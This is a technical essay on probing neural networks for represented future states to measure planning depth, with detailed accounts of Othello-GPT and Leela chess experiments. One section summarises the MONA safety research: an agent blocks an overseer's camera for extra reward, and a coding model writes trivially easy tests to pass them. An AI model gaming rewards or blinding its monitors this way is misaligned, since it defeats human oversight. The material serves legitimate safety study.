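# Probing for represented future states as a check on a neural network's planning depth

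## What planning depth is and how training can shorten it

A neural network that plays a game or writes text produces one move or word at a time. Some networks choose each one using information about moves or words that they have yet to produce. Researchers have found such information in networks that play chess and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and in language models that write rhyming verse. A network's planning depth is how many steps ahead this information reaches, counting only information that affects the present choice.

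Training can change that depth. A network whose choices used to depend on distant consequences may end up choosing based only on near ones, and its usual scores may barely move if most items in the usual tests need little foresight. Whoever runs the training would then find out late. They might find out earlier by saving copies of the network during training (checkpoints) and measuring whether the
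 distance ahead at which future states can be read from the network shrinks from one copy to the next. This is worth doing only if it gives some lead time, meaning training that passes between the internal warning and the first detectable change in behaviour. An obvious competing method is the depth-graded test, a behavioural test whose items are ordered by how many steps ahead a solver must look.

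### Lookahead, plans, search and goals

Lookahead means using information about possible future moves, states or words to choose the present output. Search is the stronger claim that the network generates several candidate plans, evaluates them and picks one. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) distinguish the two in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They argue that their chess network uses later moves along a single line of play, but say they did not test whether it compares different lines.

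*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) defines a plan as simply a sequence of future actions. A plan is represented if a researcher can read it from the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Taufeeque and colleagues call a plan causally represented if a simple model can extract it from the activations with decent accuracy, and if editing the activations so that the simple model reads a different plan makes the agent follow that plan.

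A network's planning depth can differ from the length of the plan that someone can read from it. If someone can read the next fifty moves but only the first five affect the current one, the planning depth is five.

Planning depth is also separate from having a long-term goal. A chess network's goal, winning, may be dozens of moves away, but the network could in principle pursue it by pattern alone, playing knight forks because forks tend to turn out well. Its planning depth would then be zero. Conversely, a network might look ten moves ahead for a gain on the tenth move and ignore everything after that.

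Tasks also require a certain planning depth. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) defines an "effective planning window", roughly the fewest steps of lookahead that suffice for optimal play. If a network's depth falls from twelve to six on a task with a window of four, it still looks far enough ahead for the task, but a depth below four would be too short. Choosing by near-term consequences only is usually called myopia.

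### The discount factor

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by reward. The agent acts, the environment returns a number at each step, and training shifts the network towards actions that led to higher totals. The total in question is usually the discounted return:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \gamma^3 r_4 + \cdots$$

Here $r_1$ is the next reward, $r_2$ is the one after it, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Each extra step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by $\gamma$, so 30 extra steps multiply it by $\gamma^{30}$, which is about 0.40 at $\gamma = 0.97$ and 0.04 at $\gamma = 0.9$. People summarize this discounting as an effective horizon of $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, a convention that Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026) also follow in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*.

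| Discount factor | Rough horizon in steps | Weight of a reward 30 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.04 |
| 0.97 | 33 | 0.40 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.74 |
| 0.999 | 1000 | 0.97 |

The horizon is a rule of thumb, not a cut-off. A reward exactly at the horizon still keeps a bit more than a third of its weight.

Discounting can change which move is best in Sokoban. The agent that Taufeeque and colleagues trained earned 1 for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing the level. Suppose a hasty push earns the 1 immediately but leaves the level unsolvable, while a patient route finishes the level 30 steps later. Counting only those two rewards, the patient route is worth 4.0 at $\gamma = 0.97$ and 0.42 at $\gamma = 0.9$ (both discount factors are illustrative). In the second case the objective favours the hasty push, so even an agent that maximises its return perfectly would make that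 mistake.

A low discount factor may not always show in behaviour, though. Samiei and colleagues describe a fork in which the left branch gives an immediate reward of 10 and the right branch gives 0, then 50, then −50. The right branch is worth $50\gamma - 50\gamma^2$. At $\gamma = 0.5$ this is 12.5, so the agent goes right, underweighting the loss that follows the 50. At both $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\gamma = 0.1$ it is 4.5, so the agent goes left, and someone who sees only that choice cannot tell whether the agent is far-sighted or extremely short-sighted.

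*Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) gives a less contrived example. It compares two planning agents, one of which puts extra value on gathering information. On an easy problem, both succeed at least 99% of the time at every discount factor $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 1. On two problems that require several observations before a decision, the information-gathering agent leads by 7 and 22 percentage points at $\gamma = 0.99$, but the lead disappears at $\gamma = 0.9$. A developer who ran only the easy problem would not see that the horizon had changed.

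Developers still have good reasons to lower $\gamma$. In *Reward Tweaking* (2020), a standard algorithm failed on a control task once $\gamma$ went above 0.99. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) treats a lower discount factor as a remedy for agents that plan with an inaccurate learned model of their environment. *POMRL* (2022) finds that the best planning horizon is short when data are scarce and grows as they accumulate. The best value also depends on the task. In the gridworlds of Samiei and colleagues, horizons of 16 to 32 steps worked best for collecting scattered items, and 128 steps worked best when a large prize disappeared after a time limit.

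### Other pressures towards near results

Short episodes can have a similar effect even if $\gamma$ stays the same. If every episode stops after a fixed number of steps, the return has no terms beyond the stop. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes a small gridworld in which one corner gives a reward of 50, another gives 20, each move gives −1 and the episode ends after three steps. The standard agent learned to head for whichever goal was closer. When the agent instead added its own estimate of the last state's value at the time limit, it headed for the goal with the larger reward. With the same correction, a simulated one-legged hopper that trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to keep hopping for a million steps. So the length of the episodes matters less than how the training code handles the time limit.

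For language-model agents, which work through a task by calling tools or clicking through websites, the episode limit is a cap on the number of turns. In *Elastic Horizon*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) trained agents under different caps and found that success rose with the cap up to a threshold that depended on the task, then flattened. Many developers still start with a low cap. *Long-MDR* (2026), which works up to 75 turns, explains that short episodes take less compute and that long episodes early in training consist largely of poor actions taken after the agent has lost the right direction. A cap on turns limits which consequences can affect the reward, but it doesn't measure lookahead, because an agent can take 75 turns with no foresight at all.

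Ordinary benchmarks may not reveal such a cap. Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking vs. Doing*, report that a typical task on WebArena, a benchmark for web-browsing agents, takes around six steps, so an agent trained under a cap of ten could still perform well there. *T1* (2026) reports that a model's rank on a standard benchmark of command-line tasks does not determine its rank on the long-horizon version, and recommends testing the two separately.

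A penalty on every step more directly discourages an agent from pursuing distant rewards. With a penalty of $c$ per step, a reward $R$ that is $d$ steps away is worth $R - cd$. If the agent can stop without penalty, it gains nothing by pursuing a reward more than $R/c$ steps away. For a reward of 10, that limit is 100 steps with a penalty of 0.1 and 20 steps with a penalty of 0.5. Sokoban agents can't stop without penalty, so for them the penalty mostly encourages speed. Some agents choose better actions after a few thinking steps, which are extra rounds of computation before they have to act. As a side effect, penalizing every pause gives these agents a reason to act on an incomplete plan.

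Developers also reward intermediate results, because a single reward at the end of a long task gives little information about which steps led to it. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes several such schemes for long-horizon agents. The effect of such a scheme depends largely on whether it redistributes the final reward or adds new reward. The older method RUDDER spreads the final reward over the steps without changing the total, while *AttnSR* (2026) keeps the final reward and adds step rewards. If the amounts added are badly chosen, an agent that collects the step rewards but misses the outcome can earn more than one that achieves the outcome without collecting them.

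Despite these problems, step rewards can make it possible for an agent to learn a long task. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) acknowledges this but warns that an agent may learn to produce steps that only look right. The position paper *Position* (2026) applies this concern to chatbots. Effects on a user's well-being come late and are hard to observe, so training uses engagement or helpfulness in the moment as a substitute, and the objective leaves out the long-run outcome.

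### Losses that reward only the next word

Language models learn mostly by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. This does not necessarily make them myopic, because a model's internal state at one word feeds into its predictions of later words, so training also adjusts the earlier computation to reduce errors on the later words. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) trained models in which later errors could not adjust earlier computation, to see how much this matters.

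Next-token training can still fail to teach lookahead, and *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) describes one way this happens. The task uses a star-shaped graph, with several arms running out from a central node. The model gets the list of edges, the centre and a goal at the tip of one arm, and has to write out the path from the centre to the goal. Only the first step is hard, because the path branches only at the centre. There is a single route back from the goal, so the task would be easy for a model that worked backwards from it.

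During training, however, the model receives the correct path so far as part of its input. From the second node on, it can look up the current node in the edge list and copy its neighbour, which takes no foresight. The model learns this shortcut quickly. After that, it makes errors only on the first node, so it no longer learns anything from the later nodes, which could have taught it to trace the path backwards one link at a time. The models fitted 200,000 training examples perfectly, but on new graphs they chose the correct first step no more often than chance, about one time in five on graphs with five arms. Even small models trained from scratch learned the task when they wrote the path in reverse, so the architecture did not cause the failure.

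Changing the loss can fix this. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict their own next internal state as well as the next token. These models solved nearly all the star graphs. Another of their experiments is more relevant to whether scores can hide a difference between models. They trained four models on taxi routes through Manhattan, each with a different loss. All four scored 100% on choosing a legal next turn, but when random detours interrupted the trips, the share of valid routes ranged from 85% for ordinary next-token training to 95% for the new loss.

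The obvious alternative, training a model to predict several tokens at once, does not reliably make the model look further ahead. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes this loss as an incentive to form short-horizon plans. But in Teoh and colleagues' experiments on short stories, multi-token models became worse at predicting the next token, and the information in their activations about later tokens fell off sharply with distance.

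Most of these experiments compare networks trained under different objectives. They show that some objectives produce more foresight than others, but not that switching a network to a shorter-horizon objective would erase lookahead it already had.

### When a short horizon does harm, and when developers want one

Shortening planning depth does the most damage where mistakes are irreversible. A Sokoban box pushed into the wrong corner cannot be moved out, so the agent has to foresee the problem before it pushes. Shortening also does damage where side effects are delayed, because an agent with a short horizon can collect the benefit without ever considering the later harm. Where mistakes are easy to undo and feedback comes quickly, a shallow agent may do as well as a deep one.

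Some safety researchers want agents to have short horizons. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, worry about multi-step reward hacking, in which several actions together earn a reward the designers did not intend, perhaps without any overseer noticing. One of their test environments is a gridworld where the agent should push a single box into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when a box goes in. An agent with a long horizon learns to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in for double reward. Blocking the camera earns nothing by itself, so an agent that optimises only its next reward has no reason to do it.

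MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Myopic optimization sets $\gamma$ to 0, which gives a horizon of one step. An agent trained this way alone would often be useless, so each step's reward also includes an approval term, an overseer's judgement of how much the action will help later. The overseer supplies the foresight and must judge the action without seeing how it turned out. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write trivially easy tests. The resulting model earned a higher measured reward than the one trained with MONA, but its code did worse on proper held-out tests. In another experiment, basing the approval on simulated outcomes instead of judgement brought reward hacking back.

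The MONA paper acknowledges that an agent trained this way will not discover good strategies that its overseers fail to understand, and gives the example of AlphaGo's move 37, which looked like a blunder to top players. MONA also does not prevent hacks that need only one step. The paper did not recommend the method for the systems of 2025, but proposed having it ready for much stronger ones.

Whether a drop in measured planning depth is bad therefore depends on what depth the developers wanted. MONA removes the incentive to set up future rewards, but it doesn't determine what happens inside the network. Farquhar and colleagues note that agents trained myopically can still behave sensibly over long stretches, and a network might well represent future states to predict what the overseer will approve.

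### Probes, patching and ablation

Suppose a researcher suspects that a chess network, while choosing its current move, already represents the move it will play two turns later. The easiest check is a linear probe. The researcher runs the network on thousands of positions and records, for each one, a list of activations $h$ and the square where the later move landed. The researcher then trains the probe, a very simple model that computes one weighted sum $w \cdot h + b$ for each possible square, to predict the landing square from the activations. If the probe does well on positions it was not trained on, the activations contained information about the later move.

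A probe's accuracy should be judged by how far it exceeds a baseline, because the probe can learn regularities of the game that the network itself never worked out. The baseline is the same probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights, or directly on the raw board. Jenner and colleagues report 92% for their probe and 15% for its untrained baseline. A single probe also does not measure depth. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) points out that in earlier studies the designer chose the number of steps ahead beforehand. Finding how far ahead the information reaches requires a series of probes, such as the ones Teoh and colleagues used for each distance from 1 to 20 tokens.

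Even a perfect probe shows only that information is present, not that the network uses it. For example, a network could have two internal numbers, with its output depending only on the first. If the second happened to track the move two turns later, a probe could read it with full accuracy, but deleting it would not change the output. Real networks can end up in a similar position by accident. Wu and colleagues use the term "breadcrumbs" for features that a model computes because they help with the present word and that also happen to help with later ones. Showing that a network uses the information requires changing its activations and observing the output.

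Activation patching does this with two inputs that differ slightly. Suppose a rook sacrifice wins on board A because checkmate follows, but on board B one extra pawn prevents the mate. The researcher runs the network on board A but replaces the activation at one spot with the activation from the same spot on board B. If the network's preference for the sacrifice drops sharply, that spot carried information about board A that the choice depended on. The two boards need to be similar because, if they differ in many respects, activations change all over the network and the researcher learns little about lookahead in particular.

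Researchers usually report the size of such effects in log odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the correct output. A fall of 2 in log odds takes a probability of 50% down to 12% but takes 99% only to 93%, so the second effect would look trivial in raw percentages.

Ablation removes a signal, usually by setting it to zero. In the same chess network, a researcher might cut the one link that carries information from the square of the mating move to the square of the sacrifice. If the log odds of the sacrifice then drop, this suggests that the choice depended on that link. Zeroing a signal can also disrupt the network in general, so a careful experiment cuts comparable links elsewhere and checks that the effect is much smaller.

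A null result from any of these tools is weaker evidence than a positive one. A linear probe can miss information that the network encodes nonlinearly, and an ablation can leave the output unchanged because a second pathway carries the same information.

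## Othello models: a represented present, not a represented future

Othello-GPT is a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. A linear probe missed its representation of the current board, but other researchers later found it, read it with almost perfect accuracy and changed the network's moves by editing it. These results do not show that the network plans, because they concern the current board rather than future ones.

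### Reading the board from a list of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A legal move traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and one of the player's discs already on the board, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can flip discs on the far side of the board, so working out the position from a list of moves is laborious.

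In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer (the type of network behind most language models), on 20 million games of random legal moves, written as sequences of squares. They gave it only these sequences, without the rules or any mention of a board. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because a version trained on games using only three of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of just 0.02%.

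Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the roughly 27% on a network with random weights. A probe with one hidden layer, which can combine activations nonlinearly, cut the error to 1.7%, compared with about 25% on random weights. The network seemed to store the board in a nonlinear form.

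The problem was how the discs were labelled. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) relabelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). With these labels, linear probes reached 99% accuracy by layer 4 and 99.6% at best. The labels suit a network that predicts moves for both colours, since both follow the same rules. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that such a probe works even on a single-layer Othello-GPT.

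The old labels failed because a linear probe can't compute a disc's colour from whose turn it is and whose disc it is. Let $s$ be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. Let $m$ be +1 for a disc of the player to move and −1 for a disc of the opponent. The disc is black exactly when $s$ and $m$ have the same sign. To detect this, a linear probe would need a sum $as + bm + c$ that is positive at both (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which forces $c > 0$, and negative at both (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which forces $c < 0$, so no such sum exists. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda guesses that the nonlinear probe had been reading $s$ and $m$ and combining them itself. Someone probing for plans could choose the wrong labels in the same way, by looking for "black's next move" in a network that represents "my next move".

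### Editing the board

To test whether the network uses this board, Li and colleagues edited it. They took a partial game, picked one square and adjusted the activations from layer 4 onwards until the probe's output for that square changed to the opposite colour. Then they let the network finish its computation. If the edited board had nine legal moves, for example, they took the network's nine most probable moves and counted as errors any illegal moves on that list and any legal moves missing from it.

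Nanda and colleagues got the same effect with simple addition. They replaced each activation vector $x$ with $x + \alpha d$, where $d$ is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at the chosen square and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit.

| Edit | Mistakes without the edit | Mistakes with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, positions that legal play can reach | 2.68 | 0.12 |
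| Li and colleagues, positions that legal play cannot reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues, changing a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues, removing a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The unreachable positions are the most convincing evidence. No training game contained them, so the network can't have memorized answers for them, yet its predictions matched the edited board almost perfectly.

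### Why this is no evidence of planning

Everything above concerns the board after the last move on the list. That board alone determines which moves are legal next, and because the games are random, looking further ahead would not improve the prediction. If ten moves are legal, the player chose each with probability 1/10, so the best possible prediction gives each 10%, even if one of them loses a corner five moves later. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) describes these games as capturing "valid move sequences rather than strategic depth".

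So Othello-GPT can have an accurate, causally important internal board and still have a planning depth of zero. Jenner and colleagues call board tracking "orthogonal" to their own work because their chess network receives the current position as input, and they wanted to know whether it uses later moves.

Training does encourage Othello-GPT to represent facts about the present that only later predictions need. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) trained a six-layer Othello model and sorted the occupied squares by whether flipping the disc would change the set of legal next moves. Probes read the squares that made no difference less accurately, but still better than chance. They then separated the sources of the training signal. Errors on later moves influenced how the network learned to represent these squares,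 as did its use of the same weights at every point in the game. Errors on the immediate next move had no detectable influence. However, a disc's current color is a fact about the present even if it matters only three moves later, and storing it doesn't require guessing those moves.

### How much of the board the network keeps

A probe with 99.6% accuracy over 64 squares still gets about one square wrong in every four positions, and those errors may not be random. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, fine-tuned move-predicting networks to output the whole board. The incorrect boards often had exactly the same legal moves as the true ones, so the networks had recovered enough of the position to predict the next move.

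In their main, more systematic test, they assigned random labels of 0 or 1 to boards, fine-tuned a network on 100 labelled examples and recorded how it labelled other positions, then repeated this with 100 different sets of labels. If a network treats two boards as unrelated, its labels for them should agree no more often than chance. On a scale where 0 means the labels always agree and 1 means they agree only as often as chance, a transformer scored 0.63 for pairs of boards with different legal moves and 0.46 for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves. The other four architectures also scored lower for boards with the same legal moves. All the positions came from the first ten moves of a game, so the size of the gap later in the game is unknown.

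The network still seems to represent most of the position, with a bias towards the parts that matter for its training objective. Telling which colour has more discs requires information from the whole board, and in the same study, a transformer already trained to predict the next move learned to do this with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for one without that training.

Othello-GPT computes the position in a less orderly way than the probes suggest. According to an interim analysis from 2024, which Vafa and colleagues cite in support of their own results, the network most likely uses many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. One rule marks B4 and C4 as the opponent's if the last move was A4 and both squares are occupied. It is often right, and other rules correct its errors in later layers. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) still describes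 two overall steps, in which the network updates the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30 the network often identifies the legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board, which suggests that it also uses shortcuts.

These details matter for planning because a network that updated its board one move at a time would have a component it could reuse to try out future moves. Othello-GPT can't update its board this way because it would need about one layer per move, as Nanda and colleagues point out, and it has eight layers for games of up to 60 moves.

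### More models, and games played to win

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the Othello work with seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, which they trained to predict the next move from the earlier ones. They conclude that the models learned the layout of the board, and report that the board features were highly similar across models. This extends the finding about the present board to more networks, but leaves open whether any of them represents future boards. Having a model generate several legal moves in a row would not settle this either, because each move becomes part of its input, and it can then compute the next move from the updated board without having represented it in advance.

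Expert human games are a more promising place to look for represented future states, since good players think ahead. Li and colleagues trained a second network on roughly 112,000 championship games. Its top move was illegal 5.17% of the time, and the best nonlinear probe misclassified 9.4% of squares, but these error rates may reflect the small dataset more than a different way of playing.

Li and colleagues also edited squares one at a time to see which affected the predicted move. In the network trained on random games, these were almost exactly the squares that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too. This is consistent with the network having learned something about good moves, but it could have learned which present patterns experts like without representing how the game would continue. No published study seems to have taken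 an Othello network trained to win and probed it for the moves it will play later.

*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes another weakness of championship training, which an earlier study found. A network trained on championship games can accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that leads to the same board. If small changes in the history disturb even the network's representation of the current board, a probe for its future moves might pick up patterns specific to particular openings.

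### The present-state control

Suppose a researcher probes Othello-GPT for the board two moves from now. Each move adds one disc and flips a few others. If the two moves change eight squares in total, a probe that copies the present board gets 56 of 64 squares right, or 87.5%, without any lookahead.

A random-weights baseline would not expose this. A random network hasn't worked out the board, so a probe on it would do far worse, and the difference would look like lookahead. The researcher needs a present-state control: a second probe of the same kind, trained on the same positions, that receives the true current state in place of the activations. For a future $k$ steps away, the quantity of interest is

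$$\Delta(k) = A_{\text{activations}}(k) - A_{\text{present}}(k),$$

where each $A$ is the accuracy of the corresponding probe. Scoring only the squares that change between now and then makes the comparison sharper, because copying no longer earns anything.

Even this control can be too weak. Cao and colleagues found that linear probes on Othello-GPT separate legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish the ways in which a move can break the rules. A linear probe on the raw board can't compute legality, which depends on whole lines of discs. A probe on the activations would therefore predict the next few moves better simply because the network has already processed the present board. Researchers can correct for this by also giving the control probe the legal moves and any other facts about the present that the network is known to compute, such as which discs have just flipped.

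The control can also be too strong. The network computes its activations from its input, so they can't contain more information about the future than the input does. A sufficiently powerful probe on the present board could work out a good player's next moves by itself, and $\Delta$ would fall to zero even for a network that plans. The best available remedy is to keep both probes simple, so that the comparison measures how much of the prediction the network has already computed.

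Othello-GPT would be a good test of any such method. Its training games were random, so training did not reward predicting particular future moves, and a probe that finds substantial lookahead in it is probably flawed.

The problem also arises in language models. Rofin and colleagues trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five positions ahead from the activations of Google's Gemma 2. They then checked which of the model's internal features the maps relied on. If the model were preparing for later tokens, the maps should have favoured features that mostly affect later predictions, but they relied more on features that affect the next token. Rofin and colleagues conclude that the future tokens were readable because of the "breadcrumbs" that Wu and colleagues described, not because the model was planning. The result is an average over ordinary text at one layer of a small model, so it doesn't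 rule out planning on tasks that require it, but it shows how a probe for future tokens can succeed without planning.

The network's representation of the present also changes during training, which complicates comparisons between checkpoints. With further training, the network might stop representing squares that no longer affect its output. A probe for the board three moves ahead would then lose accuracy, and a researcher who tracked only that probe would report that lookahead had shrunk in a network that never had any. The control on the true board would not reveal the error, because the true board is the same at every checkpoint. The researcher also has to probe each checkpoint for the present board and check whether that probe's accuracy fell at the same time.

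## Chess: reading later moves from a single forward pass

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine usually called Leela, avoids two of the difficulties of Othello-GPT. Its network receives the current board as input, so it doesn't have to work out the position from a list of moves. Its training also favours strong moves over merely legal ones, and whether a move is strong often depends on the moves that follow.

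### A chess engine without its search

Leela normally combines a neural network with a search program. The network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning, and the search program uses this to explore many continuations before the engine plays. Jenner and colleagues removed the search program and ran the network once on a single board. This single run from input to output, called a forward pass, produces a probability for every legal move. Any lookahead must happen within that pass.

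The network plays well enough to make this plausible. A slightly smaller version, playing without search, reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far above most amateurs. Its training also supports the idea, because the network is trained to predict in one pass the result of a search through many positions. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025), Leela plays games with the search program switched on, and the network learns to predict how often the search visited each legal move.

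Leela's network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token, the way a language model treats words, so every square has its own activations at every layer. Researchers can therefore examine what the network stores at a particular square, such as h4. The final score of a move depends only on the activations at two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on (the target square). Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network also stores future moves at the squares those moves involve, so they looked for them there.

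They also fine-tuned the network to ignore earlier positions in the game, which it normally receives along with the current one. This let them alter a board without inventing a history for it, and the network stayed as strong as before.

In this work, a "move" means one player's turn, which chess players call a half-move or ply. The first move is the player's, the second is the opponent's reply, and the third is the player's next turn.

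### Puzzles that need foresight

One puzzle serves as an example throughout. White moves a knight to g6, giving check on a square where a black pawn can take it. Black has to take, because the white queen stops the king from escaping to g8. The capture pulls the pawn off the h-file, and White's rook moves from d4 to h4, giving checkmate along that file. Judged by its immediate result, the first move loses a knight.

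Jenner and colleagues started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning first move and the best line of play for both sides. They kept a puzzle only if a much weaker network, with 390,000 parameters, gave the winning first move a probability of at most 10%, while Leela gave each of the player's correct moves at least 50%. The weak network also had to give the opponent's reply a fairly high probability, because one can't expect to read the third move from a network if it depends on an unpredictable second move. About 22,500 puzzles (2.5%) remained.

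The restriction to solved puzzles is mainly practical. If Leela finds the right move, a researcher can look for the correct continuation in its activations, but if it fails, it may be representing any of many wrong continuations, and Jenner and colleagues had no way to know which one to look for. (Sandmann and colleagues later found puzzles that Leela solves internally but answers wrongly.) The restriction would cause a problem when comparing checkpoints, though, because a network that lost its lookahead would also stop solving some of the puzzles, and selecting solved puzzles afresh for each checkpoint would exclude those failures from the measurement.

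The filter also favours sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering, the first two moves land on the same square because the opponent captures the piece that has just moved. Most of the effects that Jenner and colleagues found are weaker in the other 17%. They don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, and their experiments don't show how often it does so in an ordinary game.

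### A square that matters before anything moves there

To use activation patching, Jenner and colleagues needed a second version of each board that spoiled the winning move but changed little else. A program generated a few hundred candidates per puzzle by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece to an empty square. It kept those that pushed Leela's probability for the old best move below 10% but lowered the weak network's log odds for it by no more than 0.2. It also discarded boards that clearly improved the player's position, since the old move's probability may have fallen on them only because a better move had appeared. From the remaining boards, it chose the one that changed the weak network's move probabilities least. If a change ruins the move but barely affects the weak network's output, recognizing why the change matters probably requires some foresight.

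In the example, the altered square is h6, which lies between h4 and the black king on h8. Any piece on h6 blocks the rook's check, so the sacrifice no longer works.

The researchers then patched activations from the altered board into the original run, one square and one layer at a time. Patching h6 weakened the network's preference for the knight's move most in the early layers, h4 in the middle layers and g6 in the late layers. The early and late results follow from the setup, because the two inputs differ at h6 and the network computes the score of the knight's move partly from g6. The h4 result is surprising because the network's preference for the knight's move depends on information stored at that square, even though the square is the same on both boards and plays no part in the move.

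The same thing happened on average across the puzzles. At layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. For comparison, the researchers took the largest effect in each puzzle from any square other than the altered square and the target squares of the first and third moves. These averaged 0.55, which would take 50% down to 37%. This is a demanding comparison because it picks the most damaging of about 60 squares after seeing the effects.

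The target square of the second move was not similarly important, even in puzzles where it differs from the first move's target square. Jenner and colleagues don't know why. The opponent's reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to need much storage, or hiding the opponent's best reply from the network may not make the player's first move look any worse.

### How the information reaches the first move

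If the network stores information on h4 about the rook's move, that information must reach g6 before it can affect the knight's move. In a transformer, attention heads carry information between tokens, which in Leela are squares. For every pair of squares, each of Leela's 360 heads computes a weight that sets how much one square receives from the other, so each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights.

When Jenner and colleagues patched the heads one at a time, head L12H12, in layer 12, had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of puzzles, its largest weight carried information from the third move's target square to the first move's (from h4 to g6 in the example). The researchers describe the head as moving information "backward in time", from a later move to an earlier one.

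They then set that single weight to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. The timing also fits the patching results, in which the third move's square matters most around layers 10 and 11 and the first move's square matters most after layer 12.

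This is strong evidence for one route in some positions. In most puzzles, cutting the link did less damage, so the information probably has other routes or matters less. The result reversed in puzzles where the first two moves land on different squares, where cutting the other 4,095 weights did more damage than cutting the link. L12H12 may do a different job in those positions.

A second group of heads seems to compute what a future move would achieve. Jenner and colleagues found 22 heads whose weights resemble the moves of a knight, 27 that resemble a bishop's and 29 that resemble a rook's. If a rook will land on h4 on the third move, the rook heads could carry information from h4 to all the squares the rook would attack from there, including the one with the king.

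To test this, the researchers cut the links out of the third move's target square in the heads for the piece that would move there. They left the link to the piece's starting square intact so that the network could still represent the move. They used only puzzles that continue past the third move, so that there were later moves left to compute. In 60% of these puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5. Cutting the same links in the heads for other pieces, or cutting links from a random square, had little effect, so the drop is unlikely to come from general disruption of the network. But these heads probably also serve simpler functions, such as tracking which pieces attack each other on the current board.

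### Reading the third move with a probe

Patching and ablation show that the network uses something on the third move's square. They don't show that a researcher can read from the activations which move it is. For that, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe with the same structure as an attention weight:

$$P(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \operatorname{softmax}_y\left(h_y^\top U^\top V h_{t_1} + c\right)$$

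Here $t_1$ and $t_3$ are the target squares of the first and third moves, $h_y$ is the list of 768 activations at square $y$ after a given layer, and $c$ is a learned constant. The learned matrices $U$ and $V$ each compress 768 activations to 32 numbers. The probe multiplies the two compressed lists entry by entry and adds up the products to score how well square $y$ matches the first move's target. It does this for all 64 squares, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The probe is called bilinear because the score is linear in each list of activations separately.

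In the example, the probe receives the first move's target square, g6, which the researchers can read from Leela's output. It should then output h4. A second probe of the same form predicts the square the piece comes from. The two matrices hold about 49,000 numbers in total, compared with Leela's 109 million parameters.

Jenner and colleagues trained one such probe per layer on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. Accuracy mostly rose from layer to layer and peaked at 92% after layer 12, compared with 15% for a network with random weights. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the procedure on 23,601 solved puzzles and got about 90%.

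The random-weights baseline is weak here for the same reason as with Othello. The trained network computes facts about the present board, such as which checks are available, that would help a probe predict the third move. Without a present-state control, the probe's 92% accuracy doesn't show how much of the third move the network has computed in advance. The case for lookahead therefore rests mainly on the patching and ablation results, while the probe shows that the information is specific enough to identify a square.

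### Why an earlier attempt found nothing

In an earlier, more ambitious experiment, other researchers trained a decoder to reconstruct the current board from the early activations of an AlphaZero-type chess network, a forerunner of Leela. They then applied the decoder to later layers. If the network represented future positions in the same format as its input, the decoder would output them as boards.

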